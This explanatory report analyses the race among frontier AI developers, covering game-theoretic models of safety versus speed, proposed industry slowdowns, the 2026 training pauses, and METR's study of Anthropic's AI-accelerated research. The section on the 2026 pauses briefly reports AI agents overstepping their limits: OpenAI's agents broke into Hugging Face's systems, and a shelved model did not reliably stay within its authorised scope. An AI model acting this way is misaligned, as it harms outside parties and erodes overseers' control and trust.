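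Davidson also calculates how fast a single company's capital would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's. He imagines a monopolist in frontier AI that buys $1 trillion of factories and machines and then has nine more months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. The company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which is far too slow. He later decided that this estimate should apply to the more advanced AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion, which makes the scenario less far-fetched.

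### Third countries, war and antitrust law

Sytsma's model contains only two blocs, with no third countries that could supply one side or refuse the other. This matters for his most encouraging result. On its own, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would find it hard to restrict the leader's hardware, but it might manage with help from the Netherlands or Taiwan, where companies control essential steps in making chips. Those companies could also bargain for a large share of the profits. Davidson suggests that ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower if the leader offered too little. Kokotajlo thinks a leader with superintelligence would get around this, for example by buying ASML or outbidding it for its suppliers.

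Alliances could work against the leader or in its favor. Countries that fall behind could pool their markets, as in the example of the three small economies, or each could try to join the leader before the others did.

Neither Sytsma nor Davidson models war. In most of Sytsma's runs, a country headed for economic irrelevance would have years of warning, and it might attack while it still could. Davidson leaves war out on purpose, to find out whether one country could win by economic means alone.

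Sytsma also assumes competitive markets within each bloc, which leaves no role for antitrust law. European competition authorities already worry that control over computing power, cloud services and data could shut out rivals. A government could stop a leading company from buying its competitors or most of the world's chips. This would keep the leader from getting as far ahead of its rivals, but it could also make it harder for their country to outgrow others, because competing companies have more reason to sell their best technology abroad.

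## The view that firms and governments will change course

The forecasts behind the other three views mostly assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can and that governments let them. People who hold the fourth view doubt that this will last. They argue that competitors will have far more to gain and lose once one of them could soon gain decisive power, so how they behave in 2026 is a poor guide to how they will behave then. Some of them expect companies to race harder and take more risks, while others expect pauses, agreements or a government takeover.

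### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to finish takes the prize. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

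A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, the largest possible advantage in skill is worth exactly as much as dropping all precautions. When µ is larger, skill matters more relative to dropping precautions.

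Suppose two teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, and both choose safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by *se*ε/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

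If each team knows both teams' skill, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The follower could then catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would have a reason to take that risk.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

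| Race | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, full enmity, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because then only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team rarely wins against many competitors.

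The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. AI developers in 2026 can look up one another's benchmark scores, and the margins are small, so they resemble the most dangerous case in the last column. Like the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, this one implies that close rivals take fewer precautions than a developer with a comfortable lead.

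### When followers give up

A developer that falls behind might also leave the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when this happens in a model where two firms want the same patent. Research would be profitable for one firm, but not for both if neither ever dropped out.

If the follower can never overtake the leader in accumulated research, both firms can foresee a day when the leader would break even by continuing but the follower would still lose money. The follower would quit then, so it has no reason to spend anything before that day. It therefore drops out at the start, even if it is only slightly behind and almost as likely to make the discovery.

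Competition continues if the follower can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when research has several stages, because a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, or when firms learn about one another's progress late. In one example, each of two firms can take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither sees the other's move until the period ends. When the firms are level, both take two steps. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader took only one. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. As the delay in information shrinks towards zero, even a follower one step behind quits.

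AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another since 2024, so the theory predicts vigorous competition, which is what exists today. If automated research made overtaking impossible, followers might give up long before the leader had any decisive advantage. If progress were secret, however, a follower might keep trying because it couldn't see how far behind it was.

The theory fits AI imperfectly. Only the winner of a patent race profits, but a developer with the third-best model still has customers, and perhaps government support, so it can afford to continue without expecting to win.

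### When companies would slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At any moment, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

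A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it is under the actual, changing risk:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting slowdown of the kind studied is stable.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
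- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable, but racing whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, with the paper's discount rate, two level firms each earn 0.40 if they pace together and about 0.345 if they race, in units of their initial rate of profit. But a firm can't earn 0.40 by slowing down alone. In one case, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and then both race. The firm that slowed earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

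Between the two thresholds, each firm's conduct depends on what it expects the other to do. A public promise to slow down could greatly change what firms do if rivals believed it, even with no change in technology or law. But if the firms think the risk is low, they will not keep any such promise. They may also keep racing if capability is already far ahead of safety, because safety would take too long to catch up.

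Secrecy makes pacing harder. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if each firm's internal progress becomes visible soon enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, since their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another. In a single contest like that, knowing a rival's strength encourages gambling. A continuing agreement is possible only if firms can see how their rivals behave.

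In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing developers move than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all of them.

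| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

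When three developers race, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of winning the market, but counts only a third of the danger it adds. It would accept another month of delay only if that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas three developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the market, since a common rule delays everyone and doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

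One developer's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 27 per cent as much as a common rule would. If only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Publishing every finding immediately would work as well as a common rule, because no developer could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

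These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The 69-month figure also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, an almost 3,000-fold increase over the period. It is unclear who would pay for that while developers made hardly any effort to improve their models.

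*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a study from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, also finds that more competitors mean more danger. It assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety and that being first to AGI is enormously valuable. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

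The Chicago study gives more reason for hope about one company acting alone. If a firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one developer leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with the rest of a developer's value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In these models, a rule that binds every company can serve the companies' own interests, so a company may sincerely want regulation and still race as hard as it can in its absence.

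### Takeover and sabotage by governments

Governments could end the contest between companies without their agreement. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can be trusted to handle superintelligence. Today's gaps between American developers would then stop mattering, since their researchers and chips would serve the same project. The idea received some official support in 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

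The main criticism is that such a project could start the race it was meant to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. An open American bid for dominance would give China a reason to start its own crash programme. It would also speed up the automation of weapons, leaving both governments less time to think in a crisis.

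In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival gets close to dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Because each state would expect sabotage, none would openly bid for dominance. Competition might then stay close even if copying had become impossible, because governments would punish anyone who pulled ahead.

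The main weakness of such a threat is that it needs a visible trigger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to see, since it could happen in existing data centres. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Fear of sabotage could also make the leader in the race hurry to finish before anyone noticed.

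Some researchers see more room for cooperation. Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) analyses the contest between states as a series of games. Adding risks that build up over time to these games, such as misuse and loss of control, could lead states to cooperate to prevent the technology from spreading. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the competitors cooperate only if they believe that the danger is serious.

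*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. It proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. American companies that talk about slowing down together have since been accused of being a cartel.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, describe it as a call for the industry to deliberately slow capability development until safety research catches up. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than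 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Four consumers soon sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

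Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Others doubt that companies need one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. Gan thinks the law could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless.

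The charge that a common slowdown would be a cartel is hard to settle from the companies' motives, because they would gain both from a lower risk of catastrophe and from spending less on competing with one another. The design of a rule is better evidence. Making developers wait before using a frontier model to help build its successor would mostly restrict the leading companies, while requiring expensive audits of every developer would mostly burden small ones.

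On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit speed. Audits might still make developers spend more on safety, but in the model, developers offset some of the benefit by racing faster. If all three developers in the model raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

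Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that could slow anyone down. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a war, but neither measure limits development.

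Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban a release. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

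The proposal most relevant to a race would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. With a 90-day wait, a rival three months behind would be only about one generation of models behind, which would limit how far automated research could widen the gap. But if the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese developers could use each wait to catch up.

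Rivals responded the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. Ya Libnan points out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

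### Anthropic's lead clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a close race can weaken a promise to stop. The policy sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the February 2026 version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

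The reasoning matches the models, in which a firm that stops alone gives up its position and removes only part of the danger. But when several developers are nearly level, a policy like this would not require any of them to pause, because none has a significant lead. It would matter more if Anthropic got far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety.

In November, Anthropic did more than the clause required by delaying its next model without a significant lead. It was first on one index and tied with OpenAI on another.

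### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two substantial pauses between August and November:

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Next flagship release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| 31 August, Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
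| By 25 September, OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had better safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | On hold |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pauses, which came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and released a new flagship model the next day. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

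Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is better evidence of restraint than a short interruption, because rivals could take advantage of the cancelled release. But Astra's successor came out seven weeks later, so either OpenAI had resumed training by then or the new model had needed little more of it.

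Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the clearest sacrifice, because every later stage of a model's development has to wait for it. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. But smaller-scale research continues, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

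Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic could therefore lose its place at the front through a six-week delay, but the delay would use up only part of an American lead over China. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in many models' scores, so the delay might not be visible in public test results.

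Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. It asks Congress to make all developers wait four to six times as long. The race models predict this difference for a company that wants a slower race but doesn't want to lose it.

So far, no rival has visibly matched the delay. Google had released several Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last one 12 days before Amodei's announcement. Pressure to go further may come from the companies' own employees. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

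Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The pauses that had ended by December lasted weeks, and neither company fell out of the leading group. An extension of several months while Google and OpenAI kept training would be a much harder test, because Anthropic would have to let its rivals pass it.

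## Whether automated research widens the gap between developers

Automated research leaves rivals further behind only if it speeds them up less than the leader, or later. Suppose two developers each gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier's rate since late 2024, and one is three months behind the other, which is 3.5 points. Automated research then doubles the pace of one or both:

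| Who doubles its pace | Capability gap a year later | Time lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Both, on the same day | 3.5 points | Six weeks |
| Both, the follower three months after the leader | 7 points | Three months |
| Only the leader | 17.5 points | 15 months |

Measurements inside the leading company can't distinguish these cases, because the leader's progress is the same in all of them. The best measurements so far come from inside one company, Anthropic.

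### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough of them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, worked with data that Anthropic normally keeps secret. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

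METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

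The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by Anthropic making one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressing at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

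According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If it is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

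Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The study is therefore evidence about research that people still direct, and it doesn't measure what would happen if AI took over the research.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, which may improve faster than other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

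Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a rival could reproduce at least some of the speed-up from a description of it. Anthropic's advantage would then depend on secrecy as well as on good models.

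### Better AI or more computing power

Some critics accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI caused most of the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But developers also use chips to test ideas and to run the AI agents that write their code, and these uses could have grown much faster than training.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour of a company's researchers and the company buys no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To double its pace, the company must also double the computation available for experiments. A sensible company would do so, because researchers who produce twice as many ideas need twice as many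 tests.

On these assumptions, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect and computation for 45 per cent. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes about 44 per cent of the total acceleration to AI and about 36 per cent to research computation. Tadepalli notes that the split assumes Anthropic can keep adding computation without paying more for each extra unit. If the unit cost rises steeply, the company will add less, and AI's share will be larger.

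The two explanations imply different outcomes for rivals. If better AI is enough to speed up research, any developer with equally good models can speed up equally. If the speed-up also needs a matching increase in research computation, a developer with equally good models but little money will fall behind. A rival that can raise the money can buy the computation and close the gap without discovering anything. In this second case, automated research would add to the advantage of richer developers, whoever had the best model.

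### The developers' own measurements

The companies publish figures of their own, and most of the figures about Anthropic come from Anthropic:

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–24 level | Anthropic |
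| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026, under 1 per cent in February | Anthropic, with its own models as judges |
| Pace of model improvement, in the Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times the old pace | Anthropic |
| Pace of model improvement, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Pace of model improvement, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

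A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model. The last three rows are successive estimates of roughly the same thing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, still unreleased models.

AI appears to speed up individual employees more than it speeds up model progress, which matters more for competition. Employees think they are 12 times as productive, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Both can be true, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may have to wait for an experiment, or may spend the time saved on less valuable work. But the employees' estimate may also be wrong, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

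METR (2026) measured how AI affected the speed of open-source programmers in controlled trials. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19 per cent longer. In a later trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for programmers who had taken part before and 4 per cent for new recruits, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. The true benefit could be much larger, because the later trial lost some of the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most, but METR found that programmers' own estimates of the benefit could be quite unreliable.

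Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about the exact question in an earlier Anthropic survey and how long people had spent answering it. METR treats the polls in which staff claimed a twelvefold gain as very weak evidence.

The figure for code is less subjective but hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, but AI can easily produce code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

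Anthropic's public statements have not always exaggerated. METR also reviewed public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the spring, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

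By early November, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the policy and of METR's findings, that Anthropic had already met it. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to warn investors about such things, but it also has reasons to sound as if its technology is improving fast.

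OpenAI uses different measures. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's intern and a Claude that leads 26 per cent of research may be at the same stage of progress or at quite different ones. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it has no figure for OpenAI or Google to compare with 1.9.

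### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and now works at OpenAI, thinks people have read too much into METR's result. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. Weak recursion, which is common in the history of technology, means the technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion means the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which Ball believes has never happened.

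Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks, following goals that managers have set. He adds that Anthropic's agents run on computing power, which every leading developer has increased enormously since METR's baseline period, so he thinks money limits how fast weak recursion can go.

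Ball is writing about regulation, but his distinction also applies to competition. While recursion is weak, AI is like a very good tool. Several developers have similar tools, and each still needs experienced researchers and money to get the most out of them, so a small advantage in AI gives only a small advantage in speed. The first developer to achieve strong recursion would no longer be limited by its number of good researchers, while its rivals would be until they achieved it too.

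The boundary between AI as a research tool and AI that builds its own successor may not be sharp. A company where AI leads a quarter of the research under supervision falls somewhere between the two. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the projection has little data behind it, because Anthropic's published rise in the share of research led by AI, from under 1 to 26 per cent, took only six months and was rated by its own models.

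Whether the feedback could keep accelerating without more chips depends on the parameter *r*, the return to research effort. METR's study doesn't provide an estimate of *r* that would settle the question. AI's help was growing during the period studied, but other resources may have grown too, so a faster pace does not prove that AI alone could sustain it. If Tadepalli's formula is right and research computation stays fixed, each doubling of AI labour speeds up progress by about half, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

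METR looked for obstacles and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computation would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. It also sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, METR is not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

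### Have the developers separated?

If Anthropic had been level with its nearest rival in October 2025 and then doubled its pace while the rival's stayed the same, the rival would have been about a year behind by November 2026. No gap that large is visible among public models. OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on Epoch's index in late November, and Google's best model was four points from the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Either Anthropic started from behind, or its rivals sped up too, or its advantage is in models that outsiders can't test.

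There is good evidence that Anthropic started from behind. In a comment on the METR study, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each developer's progress on Epoch's index separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it was slightly faster again once both had, and it caught up.

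On this account, the acceleration of 2024 came largely from OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90 per cent faster in April of that year. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. If AI-assisted research had since doubled the pace of the whole frontier again, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as in 2023, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

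He therefore asks whether METR might have measured the gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. METR suspects that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low and that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation would also have to account for the timing of the later gains. METR thinks that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI, and it saw evidence for this that outsiders cannot examine.

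OpenAI's pace can help distinguish between the two explanations, because its researchers also have very capable coding agents. If such agents nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, they should also have sped up OpenAI in 2026, on top of its earlier gain from reasoning models. If Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning, OpenAI's pace should have stayed about the same.

Epoch's scores are weak evidence that OpenAI sped up. Its score rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, compared with the frontier's long-run rate of 14. This is much less than a doubling of the rate, and the calculation relies on two models whose scores are each uncertain by a few points. An unusually strong release at the end of the period could also account for the difference.

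Revenue growth earlier seemed to show a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. By the third quarter of 2026, however, both were growing by almost half in a quarter. A company can also take customers from a rival without improving its models any faster, so revenue is a poor measure of research progress.

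Followers have not been left behind so far. Open-weight models were closer behind the best closed models in mid-2026 than at the end of 2024, a period that partly overlapped with Anthropic's faster progress. Followers may have copied successfully, or research automation may still have been too limited to leave them behind.

The results so far fit convergence better than divergence, because Anthropic sped up and closed the gap with the leader. But Anthropic caught up only recently, and if it stays faster, it will eventually pull ahead. METR's estimate rose when it included unreleased models, so public scores may understate Anthropic's recent progress, but OpenAI also has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

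### When everyone speeds up at once

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear to have doubled their pace in 2026. The common cause could be automated research, with each company relying on its own models, but it could also be a new training method that spread quickly between them or heavier spending on chips. The scores could also be inflated if developers had all learned to train for the kinds of task in the index.

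The order in which developers sped up would help separate these explanations. If a new training method caused the speedup, progress should jump first at the company that invented it and later at the others, as seems to have happened with reasoning models. If more computing power caused it, the developers whose research computation grew most should speed up most. If AI caused it, the companies whose researchers use AI most effectively should speed up most, and each should speed up again when it starts using a better internal model.

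If automated research speeds up all developers equally, it doesn't by itself favour one side. The effect on the gap depends on whether followers speed up at the same time as the leader or later, which depends on whether they can use the leader's tools. A rival that rents the newest model benefits almost immediately, while one that has to build its own benefits only after a delay equal to its lag behind the leader.

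Small developers might also gain more from the same tool than large ones. Adding the equivalent of 1,000 researchers would help a start-up with 100 much more than a company with 5,000. But the start-up would lose most of the benefit if it couldn't pay for the experiments those researchers proposed. This is another reason the dispute over Tadepalli's formula matters to companies other than Anthropic.

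### What would settle it

To settle whether automated research widens the gap between developers, an evaluator would need the same measurements from several developers over several generations of models. These would include each company's scores for its internal models, dated by when training finished, because release dates depend on marketing and safety reviews. The evaluator would also need to know how much computation each company used for research and when its researchers began to rely on each new model.

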